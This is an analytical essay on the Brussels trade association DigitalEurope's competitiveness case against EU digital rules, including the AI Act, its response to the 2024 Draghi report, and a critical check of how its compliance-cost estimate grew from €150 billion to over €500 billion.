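# DigitalEurope's competitiveness case on AI rules and its response to the Draghi report

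## DigitalEurope and its 2023 manifesto

DigitalEurope is a Brussels trade association that lobbies European Union (EU) institutions on behalf of technology companies and of older industries, such as machinery, energy and health care, that increasingly run on software. In recent years it has mainly argued that EU digital rules raise companies' costs and slow their growth across borders, so that Europe falls behind the United States and China. It set out this argument in a manifesto of 7 November 2023, ten months before Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and central banker, delivered a report on European competitiveness to the European Commission. The association later used the argument to campaign for changes to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and in June 2026 the EU adopted an amending law, the AI omnibus.

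### Members and votes

In November 2026 DigitalEurope counted 137 corporations and 45 national trade associations as members, and more than 56,000 businesses in all. Nearly all of those businesses must therefore belong through a national association, such as Numeum in France or techUK in Britain, and they have no vote of their own in Brussels.

The corporate members come from several industries, both inside and outside Europe. The executive board that DigitalEurope (2026) announced in July 2026 includes people from Schneider Electric, Siemens, SAP, Nokia, Ericsson and Philips, and Cisco is the only company on it with headquarters outside Europe. DigitalEurope's *Ask the DG* (2026), a slide deck for members, shows that Microsoft and Bosch both had seats that spring. Nvidia, Roche and Eli Lilly endorse the association on its recruitment page. Companies that joined in 2025 include Renault, JPMorgan,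 American Express and NTT Data, according to DigitalEurope's *Approval of budget 2026* (2025).

Under DigitalEurope's *Statutes & By-Laws* (2023), companies and national associations vote as two blocs of equal weight. Each company has one vote whatever its size, and each country has three, which its associations share. Policy groups, of which there were six in 2026, and the working groups beneath them draft the texts, and elected chairs look for agreement. A text counts as a consensus position if no more than 10% of the votes cast in the group remain opposed. The association may record that dissent internally but does not publish it. If opposition is between 10% and one third, the text is still published as a "broad majority" position, and the objectors have a right to a printed reservation. Above one third, the staff may publish a paper setting out the conflicting views. A DigitalEurope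 paper with no visible dissent may therefore still have had opponents, and an outsider cannot tell from it whether, for example, a German machine builder and an American cloud company agreed.

That matters because of a running dispute over whom the association speaks for. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks business lobbying, describes it as a voice mainly of Big Tech. DigitalEurope (2026) replied in February 2026 that large technology companies are a small part of its membership and that every corporate member has one vote and pays the same fee (about €55,000, to judge by the 2026 budget). This answers the charge as far as formal power goes, but doesn't show who does the association's work. In April 2026, by DigitalEurope's own count, Europe accounted for 64% of the leadership posts in the policy groups and the United States for 29%, and a single member could hold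 up to five posts as chair or vice-chair across all groups.

The association has good access to EU policymakers. It took part in the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, as it told prospective members (DigitalEurope, 2021), and in July 2025 it presented its views to a working party of national officials (Council of the EU, *Presentation by DigitalEurope*, 2025). Non-profit groups that analysed the EU's lobbying register put DigitalEurope among the ten biggest spenders in the digital sector, alongside Meta, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon, according to The Brussels Times' *Big tech lobby spending hits new record in Brussels claims report*.

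### The AI Act in outline

Most EU laws start as a proposal from the Commission, the EU's executive. The elected European Parliament and the Council of national ministers then amend the text, and both must approve it. A regulation applies directly in all 27 member states, while a directive needs a national law in each. National authorities still handle much of the enforcement of a regulation, and they can interpret the same article differently.

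The AI Act is a regulation. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, and Parliament and Council adopted it in 2024, so everything DigitalEurope wrote about it in 2023 concerned a draft. In its 2024 form the Act sorts uses of AI by risk:

- It bans a few practices outright, such as social scoring.
- High-risk AI systems carry the heaviest duties. A system is high-risk either because of its use (sorting job applicants, scoring credit, some kinds of policing) or because it is a safety part of a product that EU law already regulates.
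- Chatbots and deepfakes carry duties of disclosure: people must be able to learn that they are dealing with a machine or looking at a fabricated image.
- Most other software, such as spam filters, has almost no new duties.

The company that develops a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and reach suitable levels of accuracy and cybersecurity. It must then check the system against all these requirements in a conformity assessment. For many uses the company does this itself, and for others an outside body is involved. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Their developers must provide documentation to companies that build on the models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers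 of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks.

The legal duties are broad (accuracy must be "appropriate", for instance), and engineers need something more definite. Harmonised standards provide this through technical specifications, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A product that follows them is legally presumed to comply. The maker may use another method but must then show that it is good enough. A compliant product carries the CE mark, also found on toys and electrical goods, and can be sold throughout the EU.

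Annex I of the Act, which lists existing product laws in two sections, matters a great deal to DigitalEurope's industrial members. Section A covers machinery, toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices, among others. If AI is a safety part of such a product, or is itself the product, and the product law requires an outside check, the high-risk duties apply directly. A maker of medical scanners, for example, must then follow both the Act and the product law. Section B covers cars, aircraft, trains and ships. For these, the duties apply only once the EU revises the product law to take the Act's requirements into account.

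### The manifesto's evidence

DigitalEurope's 2023 manifesto, *Europe 2030*, sets out 20 proposals for the EU term from 2024 to 2029. It opens with a scorecard. The EU's share of world revenue from information and communication technology fell from 21.8% in 2013 to 11.3% in 2022. About 8% of small and medium-sized firms sold across a European border, the same as in 2019, against DigitalEurope's target of 30% by 2025. Only 11% of the world's most profitable technology companies had their headquarters in the EU. About 8% of EU companies used AI, and on the current path 20% would do so in 2030, against an official EU target of 75%. The manifesto also cites a survey of DigitalEurope's own members, in which eight in ten said that the business environment and regulatory burden had significantly worsened in five years.

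The manifesto's figures are fairly convincing evidence of weakness, and many come from the Commission's own monitoring, but they are thin evidence about the effects of regulation. The fall in revenue share covers a period that ended before the Data Governance Act, the Data Act or the AI Act applied. Of the big digital laws that the manifesto criticises, only the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that has applied since 2018, could have done much to cause the fall. The share could also have halved because American and Chinese companies grew quickly. The cross-border figure stayed flat while the volume of digital law rose. It might have risen without the new laws, since the pandemic pushed so much trade online, but older obstacles could explain the lack of growth equally well. DigitalEurope itself names several, such as tax paperwork and differing national labels.

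### The diagnosis

DigitalEurope's explanation is an "unprecedented quantity and tangle of regulation". Its director general, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, called it a "tsunami" in the launch statement (DigitalEurope, 2023). The manifesto argues roughly that small firms have few people, and time spent working out which rules apply is time not spent on the product. When a firm expands into a second country, it meets another authority, which may interpret the same EU law differently, and some countries add their own requirements. The number of bodies to consult or report to also keeps growing. A US company gets a large home market before it faces anything similar, so the European firm stays small or leaves. The association's leading example was the GDPR, a single text that national authorities enforce differently, and it expected the new data laws to repeat the pattern.

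The manifesto complains that Europe has too much law and that it has 27 national versions of it. These complaints sometimes conflict, because a new EU regulation adds to the total but can also replace or forestall 27 national laws, which may leave a firm that wants to expand better off. DigitalEurope recognises this. Its first proposal was "one market, one set of digital rules", and it wanted the Commission to take governments to court more often when they depart from the common rules.

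The manifesto also argues that laws accumulate because officials, members of parliament and governments holding the Council's rotating presidency get credit for passing them, while hardly anyone gets credit for removing one.

### The remedies that bear on AI

DigitalEurope wanted no more legislation in 2030 than in 2023, with strict enforcement of "one in, one out". It proposed to measure this against a catalogue of EU digital laws kept by Bruegel, a Brussels think tank. Counting laws is crude, since one long regulation can cost more than ten short ones. The Commission's version of "one in, one out" offsets administrative costs instead. DigitalEurope also wanted cuts in business reporting duties, using the Commission's informal target of 25% as the reference point.

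DigitalEurope also wanted two kinds of sandbox, a term that usually means a setting in which a company tries out a new product under a regulator's supervision. In the first, which would be compulsory, companies would test every draft law before the Commission formally proposed it, to find overlaps and unworkable duties while changes were still easy to make. In the second, companies would test products after a law took effect, and a company that finished would gain a presumption of conformity with the key requirements, much as if it had followed a harmonised standard.

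The AI Act provides for sandboxes of the second kind. The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, lists legal certainty and faster market access among their aims in *AI regulatory sandboxes*. A firm leaves with a report that authorities take into account, but it does not get the presumption DigitalEurope wanted. A decent reason for the refusal is that anyone can read a harmonised standard and check a product against it, whereas a sandbox result depends on what one authority and one company agreed. If 27 countries could grant presumptions this way, a firm might seek out the most lenient, and the divergence criticised in the manifesto would get worse.

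Finally, DigitalEurope wanted to change what officials get credit for. The commissioner for the single market would be accountable for the number of trade barriers removed, and other digital policymakers for progress towards the EU's digital targets. The association would also award an annual prize to policymakers who reduce regulatory burden. None of these measures accounts for what a rule achieved, so a duty to report accidents with a medical device would count only as a burden.

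### Nine interviews about the draft AI Act

DigitalEurope had already tried the first kind of sandbox. It published its report on the trial, *Sandboxing the AI Act*, in June 2023, and five months later the manifesto cited the trial as a road test with nine European firms.

For the trial, the research company Savanta held in-depth interviews between 2 March and 20 April 2023 with nine start-ups and small firms from eight countries, mostly with their chief executives. DigitalEurope chose all nine from past nominees for its Future Unicorn Award. They included Aleph Alpha, a German developer of language models, Graphcore, a British chip designer, and Veriff, an Estonian company that verifies identities online. The interviewers asked what the firms knew about the draft, how they would comply and how they expected it to affect their business. Nobody tested a product against the draft's requirements,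 and no regulator supervised a test. The trial report says that its numbers are not representative.

The trial produced no figure for the cost of compliance, the central question in the competitiveness argument. All the firms expected to pay something, and they mentioned lawyers, a quality or risk manager, certification fees, and people who could translate legal text for software engineers. Several thought the largest cost for a small company would be the other work its staff did not get done. But the firms could not estimate the amounts, because the text was still changing and the standards did not exist. Their expectations depended heavily on the risk class. Firms that saw themselves as low-risk regarded the Act as a necessary cost that might even bring in business, while those that expected the high-risk label feared substantial costs and delays. One had already had to give up its belief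 that it was not high-risk.

About two thirds of the participants had only basic knowledge of the draft, and most did not know how harmonised standards work. That weakens their forecasts, but it is also informative, since these were AI companies and the proposal was almost two years old. Half expected to need six to twelve months to comply once the standards were final, and others expected more than a year. The trial's most useful result, it seems to me, is that participants counted their preparation time from the final standards, so they would be unprepared for a law that took effect before the standards were ready.

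Interviewees disagreed about how the Act would affect competitiveness. Jonas Andrulis of Aleph Alpha reported that investors were pushing the company to put the American market first. A few firms would consider moving if compliance hurt their products. Others thought that meeting the Act's requirements would win them customers in Europe and abroad. Aleksander Tsuiman of Veriff welcomed the prospect of a uniform rule replacing fragmented national laws. DigitalEurope drew on the interviews to recommend, among other things, a clearer scope, standards in time for the Act's application, gradual implementation and money to help small firms comply, but it did not recommend dropping the Act.

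### Public money, skills and the CE mark

Much of the manifesto concerns investment and skills rather than cutting rules. DigitalEurope wanted a quarter of all EU and NATO funds to go to digital projects, and a new fund that would pool EU, national and private money for green technology. It asked for at least ten cybersecurity campuses, a European "skills passport" that employers in every country would recognise, and easier immigration for highly qualified workers. European countries were spending 2.32% of their output on research, short of the association's 3% target. If Europe lags partly because it has too little investment and too few specialists, as these requests imply, lighter regulation can close only part of the gap. DigitalEurope did not estimate how much.

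The manifesto is fairly favourable to the AI Act. Its sharpest criticism is of the data laws, and the AI Act appears in a proposal on global standards, as one of the laws that would extend the CE mark from physical goods to digital services. DigitalEurope called the system behind the mark one of Europe's success stories and thought the mark could make Europe "the place for trusted digital and green business applications" if it also covered AI and cybersecurity. It wanted a global standard on responsible AI as a priority, with separate European standards only for needs specific to Europe.

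This was consistent with its earlier position. In December 2022, DigitalEurope's *The AI Act* (2022) expressed the association's and its national members' support for the draft's objectives and its focus on high-risk uses, but also their reservations about how far the law would reach. A joint statement on 23 November 2023, DigitalEurope's *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023), came two weeks after the manifesto and near the end of negotiations on the Act. It named two remaining problems: the treatment of general-purpose models and the risk of a poor fit with existing sector-specific laws. By June 2025, the association was asking, in its *Digital simplification package* (2025), for changes to the adopted Act.

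## The response to the Draghi report in 2024

Commission president Ursula von der Leyen asked Mario Draghi for his report in September 2023, according to the European Commission's web page *The future of European competitiveness*. DigitalEurope published its manifesto two months later, and Draghi delivered his report in September 2024. DigitalEurope had time to prepare, and in June 2024 it published a letter and a study that it would draw on that September.

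### The June letter and the technology study

The heads of three European business associations, Bonefeld-Dahl, Butters and Delberghe (2024), sent *Joint letter* to EU leaders on 17 June, when the leaders were due to discuss Draghi's coming report over dinner. The first of their four requests was for "implementation, enforcement and facilitation, not more regulation". They argued that the EU had just finished an ambitious legislative programme and should now apply those laws consistently and with less burden on companies. They did not ask for the repeal of any law. They also wanted more trade with like-minded countries, climate targets that fit industrial policy better, and a completed Capital Markets Union, the EU's long-running plan to join up national capital markets so that savings in one country can finance companies in another.

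Two days later DigitalEurope published a study it had commissioned from the consultancy Frontier Economics. Its main finding was that the EU trailed in seven of eight "critical technologies", a European Commission term for technologies that matter to economic security.

Frontier Economics' *Analysis of the EU's Positioning in Critical Technology Value Chains* (2024) scored each technology on 15 indicators. Five concern science, such as the number of research papers and how often other researchers cite them. Ten concern industry, including patents, start-up funding and exports. On each indicator, Frontier divided the EU's value by that of the best country, or by the average of the top three where one or two countries were far ahead. It averaged the results within each group, then gave science a weight of one third and industry two thirds (half each for quantum computing, where the industry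 is young). In AI, the EU scored 46% for science and 57% for industry, or 53% overall. The United States scored 70% overall, and no country reached 100% because none led on every indicator.

These are the overall scores, with the comparison country that Frontier used:

| Technology | EU | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced connectivity (mobile networks) | 71% | US 60% |
| Additive manufacturing (3D printing) | 69% | US 56% |
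| Space | 69% | US 87% |
| Energy | 61% | China 62% |
| Biotechnology | 57% | US 67% |
| Quantum computing | 57% | US 70% |
| Artificial intelligence | 53% | US 70% |
| Semiconductors | 45% | US 62% |

The scores don't support the headline. The EU came first in two technologies, connectivity and 3D printing, and in energy it was one point behind China and well ahead of the United States. Frontier's summary counts only connectivity as a lead, perhaps because it is the only score above 70%, Frontier's threshold for high competitiveness. DigitalEurope was still using "seven of the eight" that November, in *Winning the Tech Race* (2024). *The EU's Critical Tech Gap* (2025), a later edition of DigitalEurope's report on the study, states that the EU "leads in 3 out of 8", although the scores had not changed.

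Some of the scores are also rough. Frontier could not find trade figures for AI, so it used those for computer programming, consultancy and information services. For 3D printing it used figures for machinery in general, which Europe has long exported in large quantities. Frontier warned that its AI data included little on business applications, where European companies are stronger, and so may understate the EU's position.

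None of the 15 indicators measures regulation, so the study could not test whether rules caused a gap. Frontier did recommend a more integrated single market, citing OECD work on barriers in telecoms and computer services. It also pointed to the difficulty of raising capital for research that is not yet a product. DigitalEurope itself named "stringent regulations" as one of three causes in its foreword to *The EU's Critical Tech Gap* (2024), along with a lack of scale and too little investment. The scores provide little support for regulation as a cause. The EU does worst in semiconductors, an industry that the GDPR and the AI Act barely affect, and its share of world chip production had already fallen from 24% in 2000 to 8% in 2021.

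### Draghi on digital rules

Draghi's report, *The future of European competitiveness*, came out on 9 September 2024 in two volumes, a strategy (Part A) and a longer analysis (Part B). In Part A, Draghi (2024) counted around 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks across the member states. That is about ten regulators per country, so only a company operating in every member state would deal with all of them.

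Draghi's main objection was to laws that dictate business practices in advance to prevent possible harm. His example was the AI Act, which places extra duties on general-purpose AI models above a fixed threshold of computing power that some leading models had already passed. He also said that limits on storing and processing data raise costs and make it harder to assemble large data sets for training AI. He thought these burdens favoured large companies, often from outside Europe, because they can afford to comply, while young companies might stay out of the EU.

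Part B of *The future of European competitiveness* (2024) examines the GDPR more closely. The law lets governments set their own rules in 15 areas. For instance, the age at which a child can consent to data processing ranges from 13 in Belgium to 16 in Germany. Germany alone has 16 data protection authorities. Draghi put the cost of compliance at up to €500,000 for a small or medium-sized firm and up to €10 million for a large one. The figure for large firms comes from a survey of planned spending, so it is weaker evidence than a record of actual spending.

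On AI, Draghi called the aims of the GDPR and the AI Act commendable but saw a risk that the two laws overlap or conflict. He wrote that the EU faced an "unavoidable trade-off" between stronger upfront safeguards and lighter rules that encourage investment, though he wanted the lighter rules "without lowering consumer standards". He proposed common terms for national AI sandboxes, a review of the main AI rules about every three years, a simpler GDPR that all EU countries enforce in the same way, and an end to its overlaps with the AI Act. He did not propose repealing either law.

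Draghi also wanted a Commission vice-president for simplification, and he wanted each new Commission to spend at least its first six months testing existing law before proposing more. He would cut companies' reporting duties by 25%, and by up to 50% for small and medium-sized firms. Much of this resembles DigitalEurope's manifesto, including the 25% cut.

### Capital, scale and joint debt

Draghi treats rules as one of several causes of Europe's slower productivity growth. He argued that Europe's productivity has fallen behind America's since the mid-1990s mainly because Europe missed the first internet boom. Excluding the technology sector, productivity in the two economies grew at about the same pace over the past twenty years.

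A lack of venture capital is part of the explanation. Investors raise 5% of the world's venture capital in the EU, compared with 52% in the United States and 40% in China. But Draghi doubted that a shortage of capital was the root of the problem. Start-ups in a fragmented market have weaker growth prospects, so they seek less money, and the most promising ones look for American investors and customers. The EU is also short of technology specialists. Part B reports 203 graduates in information and communication technology per million inhabitants in the EU, compared with 335 in the United States, and notes that many of Europe's specialists leave for better jobs.

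Draghi reported a smaller decline in Europe's share of world technology revenue than DigitalEurope did. He had the share falling from 22% in 2013 to 18% in 2023, while DigitalEurope's manifesto has it falling from almost the same level in 2013 to 11.3% by 2022. The two must define the sector or its companies differently.

Draghi's most expensive proposal was extra investment of €750–800 billion a year, or 4–5% of EU output, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *Draghi Report makes wide ranging recommendations to boost European competitiveness*. This would pay for decarbonisation and defence as well as digital technology. Draghi compared it with the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme of 1948–51, which added about 1–2% of output a year in recipient countries. He expected private investors to need public support and wanted a single EU regulator for securities markets to help savings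 move across borders. He also proposed that the EU regularly issue joint debt to pay for common projects, if governments could agree on the political conditions and on stricter rules for their own borrowing.

### The statement of 9 September

DigitalEurope responded on the day the report was published. In *Our reaction to Mario Draghi's report* (2024), Bonefeld-Dahl welcomed the central place Draghi gave to digital technology and added, "And the answer is not more regulation." She endorsed simpler rules on AI and privacy, more investment across Europe in critical technologies, better commercial use of research, fewer barriers to growth, and more technology in the industries where Europe is already strong.

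Bonefeld-Dahl's line about regulation fits only part of the report. Draghi wanted several new laws, among them an "EU Cloud and AI Development Act", mandatory EU rules for sensitive cloud services, and a company statute that innovative start-ups could choose instead of national ones. The statute suits DigitalEurope, which had called in its manifesto for one set of digital rules instead of 27. Bonefeld-Dahl may have meant only that companies should face no new burdens, but she did not make that distinction.

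The statement leaves out joint borrowing, the €750–800 billion, the Capital Markets Union and the shortage of skills. Her reference to "pan-European investment" touches on the first two but doesn't specify who would pay. These omissions don't amount to opposition, since DigitalEurope had asked for the Capital Markets Union in the June letter and for public money and skills in the manifesto. But they make Draghi's report seem much more about regulation than it is.

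The statement also omits Draghi's wish for European control over encryption and security when public bodies buy cloud services, and for a preference for European chips in public purchasing. Those ideas could easily divide an association that includes both Microsoft and European manufacturers.

Bonefeld-Dahl supported her case with three statistics. The first was the seven of eight technologies, and the second was that 30% of the EU's "unicorns", start-ups worth more than $1 billion, had left. Draghi's figure is 27%, which is close enough. Of the 147 unicorns founded between 2008 and 2021, 40 moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. But Draghi attributed the moves to American capital and the size of the American market as well as to rules. The third statistic needs more checking.

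### Four times as much regulation

DigitalEurope said twice in the statement that the EU had put in place four times as much regulation as the United States since 2019. It gave no source, but the claim matches figures that Draghi published the same day. The EU passed around 13,000 acts between 2019 and 2024, while the US Congress enacted around 3,500 laws and passed around 2,000 resolutions. DigitalEurope did not include Draghi's warning that different political and legal systems obscure any direct comparison.

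The ratio depends on what goes into each total. Part B divides the EU's acts into 515 that Parliament and the Council passed under the ordinary procedure, 2,431 other legislative acts, 5,713 implementing acts, 954 delegated acts and 3,442 acts of other kinds. The Commission writes delegated and implementing acts mostly to fill in the details of existing laws, and an implementing act may do no more than protect the name of a regional cheese.

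| What the count includes | EU | US | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All EU acts; US laws only | 13,000 | 3,500 | 3.7 |
| All EU acts; US laws and resolutions | 13,000 | 5,500 | 2.4 |
| EU legislative acts only; US laws only | 2,946 | 3,500 | 0.8 |

DigitalEurope's "four times" rounds up the ratio in the first row, which leaves out resolutions. There is a fair argument for leaving them out, since many only express an opinion or set Congress's internal rules. But Draghi's American figures also omit the detailed rules written by federal agencies, because they come from GovTrack, a website that tracks Congress. Those rules correspond roughly to the EU's delegated and implementing acts. Adding about 7,500 agency rules over the period, or some 1,400 a year, would bring the American total in the second row level with the European one, and US agencies normally issue more than that.

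So the figures do not show that the EU regulated four times as much. Nor does the third row show that it regulated less, because a single law like the AI Act can have more effect than a hundred small amendments. The totals also cover every subject from fisheries to banking, and they leave out the laws of the 27 member states and the 50 US states.

Comparing the EU with its own past avoids most of these problems. According to Part B, the EU passed more legislative, delegated and implementing acts in 2019–2024 than in the previous five years. Dansk Industri, a Danish business federation, found that the number of regulations in force in Denmark rose by 63% between 2001 and 2023. DigitalEurope would have had good evidence for saying that the volume of rules is growing.

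### Do the rules cause the gap?

In surveys that Draghi cites, more than 60% of EU companies see regulation as an obstacle to investment, and 55% of small and medium-sized firms call regulation and paperwork their greatest challenge. But respondents have little reason to play the problem down, and what companies did is stronger evidence than what they say in surveys.

The best evidence concerns the GDPR. Mert Demirer and three colleagues, whose work Draghi uses in Part B, compared companies in the EU with similar ones in the United States. After the law took effect, the European companies stored 26% less data than the American ones and processed 15% less. This is a large effect, but a privacy law is partly meant to make companies hold less data, and a fall in stored data doesn't necessarily mean a fall in innovation. Rebecca Janssen and three other economists measured innovation more directly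 in their 2022 paper *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. They tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play store from 2016 to 2019 and estimated that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and that the number of new ones fell by half. Some of the lost apps may have depended on data they should never have had, but this is unlikely to account for all of them.

These findings make it likely that digital rules can suppress new products. It is less clear that the rules explain why Europe trails America, because the GDPR also binds American companies that serve Europeans. DigitalEurope and Draghi answer that compliance costs weigh most on small companies, and that an American start-up can grow large at home before it has to pay them. That is plausible, but neither study measures it. No one in 2024 could have measured the effect of the AI Act either, because its duties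 had not begun to apply.

Timing is a bigger problem for the competitiveness argument. According to Draghi's figures, output per hour in the EU reached 95% of the American level in 1995 and has since fallen below 80%. The gap began to open long before the GDPR and the digital laws that followed it, so they cannot have started it, though they may make it harder to close.

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argued in her 2024 article *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* that digital regulation explains less of the gap than Europe's capital markets, fragmented single market and trouble attracting talent do. Her point about capital gets some support from EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, which estimated that the EU needs another €157 billion of investment a year to meet its 2030 digital targets, at least a quarter of it from public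 funds. Lighter rules might attract some of the private investment, but they are unlikely to raise the public funds.

The two explanations overlap, however, because differing national rules cause much of the market's fragmentation. In Draghi's account, these rules keep companies small, and small companies attract less capital. People who blame "regulation" or "fragmentation" can have in mind the same start-up struggling to expand across a border, but they disagree about the remedy. A single securities regulator or a European company statute would require more EU law, so either would make Europe look worse on a simple count of acts.

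*Draghi disappoints on digital* (2024), published by the think tank Bruegel two days after the report, accepted most of Draghi's diagnosis, including high compliance costs, but criticised his remedies on different grounds. It argued that Draghi treated digital technology as a narrow sector worth 5.5% of EU output and so put too much weight on telecoms networks, chips and data centres. For example, Draghi had blamed the weakness of European cloud companies partly on expensive electricity and land, but American companies pay the same prices for their data centres in Europe. The European companies lack the software and business services that customers want along with the computing power.

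Bruegel expected the cost of training the largest AI models to outgrow EU budgets, and preferred private venture capital to public computing centres. European industry could adapt existing open models with its own data. Adapting them needs far less computing power and no extra public money. Companies might still need policymakers' help to get access to the data, since few owners had shared it voluntarily.

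This criticism supports DigitalEurope's case on one point. Bruegel backed a simpler GDPR with uniform enforcement, which it thought would greatly lower costs for digital start-ups. It also warned that strict enforcement of EU privacy and copyright law would make the huge data sets needed for AI models prohibitively expensive to assemble. DigitalEurope's statement did not mention copyright.

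## How the estimate of compliance costs grew

Draghi's report also gave DigitalEurope a figure for what EU rules cost companies. In January 2025 the association put the cost at €200 billion. By the end of the year its estimate had grown to more than €500 billion, and most of the increase came from one survey question.

### €150 billion and €200 billion

On 27 January 2025, two days before the Commission was due to publish a competitiveness strategy, Bonefeld-Dahl and eight chief executives wrote to von der Leyen and three of her vice-presidents. The eight included the heads of Bosch, SAP, Nokia, Philips and Schneider Electric. Their letter, DigitalEurope's *CEOs agree* (2025), called on the Commission to "cut the €200 billion compliance burden". A footnote cited the "Draghi report", with no page number.

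The €200 billion figure appears in Part B of Draghi's report as an estimate of the gains Europe's economy misses each year, partly because it has too few common rules. Draghi wrote that the Stoiber Group had in 2014 estimated the EU's administrative burden at €150 billion a year, or 1.3% of output. He then added the gains from removing complex procedures, excessive national requirements and differing labelling standards, and called the total the "opportunity cost of a lack of harmonisation". The chief executives agreed with Draghi that the EU should have one set of business rules, but they presented his estimate of missed gains as a cost that companies pay.

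Draghi doesn't explain how he arrived at €150 billion, and the figure is hard to trace. He cites a short European Parliament note, Reynolds and Orav's *Stoiber Group on administrative burdens in EU law* (2014), but its online summary gives no total. The Stoiber Group, chaired by the former Bavarian premier Edmund Stoiber, advised the Commission on cutting paperwork from 2007 to 2014. Its final report, the High Level Group on Administrative Burdens' *Cutting Red Tape in Europe* (2014), puts the measured burden at €123.8 billion a year. The report does mention €150 billion, but as the yearly growth in output that the Commission expected from cutting the burden by a quarter. The group also thought that the laws it covered caused about 80% of all EU paperwork, which would put the total burden at about €155 billion, close to Draghi's figure.

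On any of these readings, the 2014 figure has little to do with digital rules. About 70% of the measured burden came from VAT and customs, and the 13 policy areas covered did not include data protection or digital technology. The group also measured only administrative burden, the cost of supplying information required by law. It treated compliance costs, such as the cost of redesigning a product to meet a new standard, as separate and did not measure them.

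The group acknowledged that the measurement was rough. Consultants studied about a fifth of the information duties in workshops and interviews, and experts estimated the rest. The consultants had data from ten countries and extrapolated to the other 17. Their total also describes the burden before the EU started to cut it. By 2014 the EU had adopted measures that the group expected to save companies €33.4 billion a year.

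### From one year's answers to €500 billion

DigitalEurope published its annual member survey on 18 December 2025. In the press release, DigitalEurope (2025) reported that members' compliance burden was growing by 12%. If that rate had held since 2014, it reasoned, Draghi's €150 billion "could be above €500 billion" today, or roughly 3% of EU output. Growth of 12% a year for 11 years does bring €150 billion to about €522 billion.

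The 12% is an average for one year, from 104 answers. According to the survey slides from DigitalEurope (2025), 22% of respondents said their legal and compliance costs in Europe had fallen or stayed the same, 37% said they had risen by 10%, 32% by 20%, and 9% by more than 20%. The options shown on the slides jump from no change to 10%, so a company whose costs had risen by 4% could not answer accurately. The average also treats a fall as no change and gives a company with 50 employees the same weight as one with 50,000.

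A much bigger problem is the assumption that costs rose as fast in each of the previous ten years as in 2025. DigitalEurope had evidence against this. The 109 members it surveyed in October 2024 reported a 13% increase over the past five years, according to DigitalEurope's *The Executive Brief*. That is about 2.5% a year. Costs may well have accelerated in 2025, when more of the new digital laws began to apply, but that would be a reason not to project the 2025 rate back to 2014.

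The total depends almost entirely on the growth rate:

| Assumed growth from €150 billion in 2014 | Total in 2025 |
|---|---|
| 12% a year (2025 member survey) | €522 billion |
| 6.3% a year (small chemicals firms, in Draghi's Part B) | €294 billion |
| Same pace as EU output, so still 1.3% of it | about €230 billion |
| 13% every five years (2024 member survey) | €196 billion |

The second row uses a Commission analysis that Draghi cites. In that analysis, the yearly compliance cost for a small or medium-sized chemicals firm rose from €332,500 in 2014 to €577,000 in 2023. Chemicals is a heavily regulated industry, so the average company's costs have probably grown more slowly.

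The third row matters because of how DigitalEurope later described its method. In March 2026, it and other industry groups called for changes to the AI Act in their *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026), telling lawmakers that compliance costs "may now reach around €500 billion per year". A footnote describes this as the 2014 estimate adjusted "to current economic scale", but adjusting for the size of the economy gives about €230 billion. The footnote links to the December press release without mentioning the 12% or the "if" attached to it. It also wrongly calls the 2014 figure an estimate of compliance costs.

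A day later, Bonefeld-Dahl (2026) wrote in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* that complying with overcomplicated rules could cost the EU around €500 billion a year "under some estimates". The only source she cites is DigitalEurope's own calculation. She also reports that members' compliance costs rose by 13% over the past six years. At that pace, €150 billion in 2014 would have grown to about €188 billion.

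According to the Commission, Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, put the recurring administrative costs of existing rules for businesses at about €150 billion in 2022. This is also an approximation, and its method may differ from the Stoiber Group's, but growth of 12% a year from 2014 would have brought the Stoiber Group's figure to about €370 billion by 2022.

Full compliance costs could nevertheless be as high as €500 billion, because redesign, testing and new equipment may cost companies far more than paperwork does. But DigitalEurope applied a growth rate to a figure for paperwork and did not estimate those other costs.

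### What the member surveys can show

In all, 138 companies answered at least part of the 2025 survey. That is a good response for an association with fewer than 200 direct members, so the survey is a decent guide to their opinions. It is less reliable on their costs, which members report themselves. The Stoiber Group found that companies' irritation with a duty often has little to do with what it costs them. Environmental law, for instance, caused less than 1% of the burden the group measured, though businesses thought the share was much higher.

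DigitalEurope reported that 30% of its members "felt positive about Europe" in 2023 and only 8% did in 2025. But in 2023 and 2024 it asked members how the business environment had developed over five years, while in 2025 it asked about one year. Companies are less likely to notice a change over a single year. Consistent with this, the share answering "stayed the same" rose from 24% in 2024 to 47% in 2025.

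The 2023 and 2024 results can be compared, and they support DigitalEurope's case. The share of members who saw an improvement fell from 30% to 16%, and the share who saw things getting worse rose from 42% to 60%.

The 42% is hard to reconcile with the eight in ten that DigitalEurope gave in its manifesto. The manifesto also mentions regulatory burden, so it may draw on a different question. For the business environment alone, the slides show about half the manifesto's share.

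The press release also misreports one of the survey's results. It says European firms go abroad to grow, especially to the United States, "which 36% identify as their highest-growth market". But 36% is the share among all 77 companies that answered, 29 of which were American. Among the 32 European companies, the share was 28%, while 44% were growing fastest in Europe. DigitalEurope contrasted that 44% with the 50% of Japanese members growing fastest at home, but only 16 Japanese companies answered, so one different answer would have moved the Japanese figure by about six points.

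### What the AI Act costs

The €500 billion estimate is meant to cover the cost of complying with EU rules on every subject. DigitalEurope's estimates for individual digital laws are far lower: €60.2 billion a year for two cybersecurity laws, €3.3 billion for the AI Act and €235 million for data sharing under the Data Act. Together these make up about an eighth of the total, and the AI Act alone makes up less than 1%.

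*The Executive Brief* takes the €3.3 billion from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), which the think tank CEPS and two consultancies produced for the Commission. The figure is based on the assumption that 10% of AI systems are high-risk. The study estimated that the Act's requirements would add 17% to the cost of a high-risk system if the company met none of them already.

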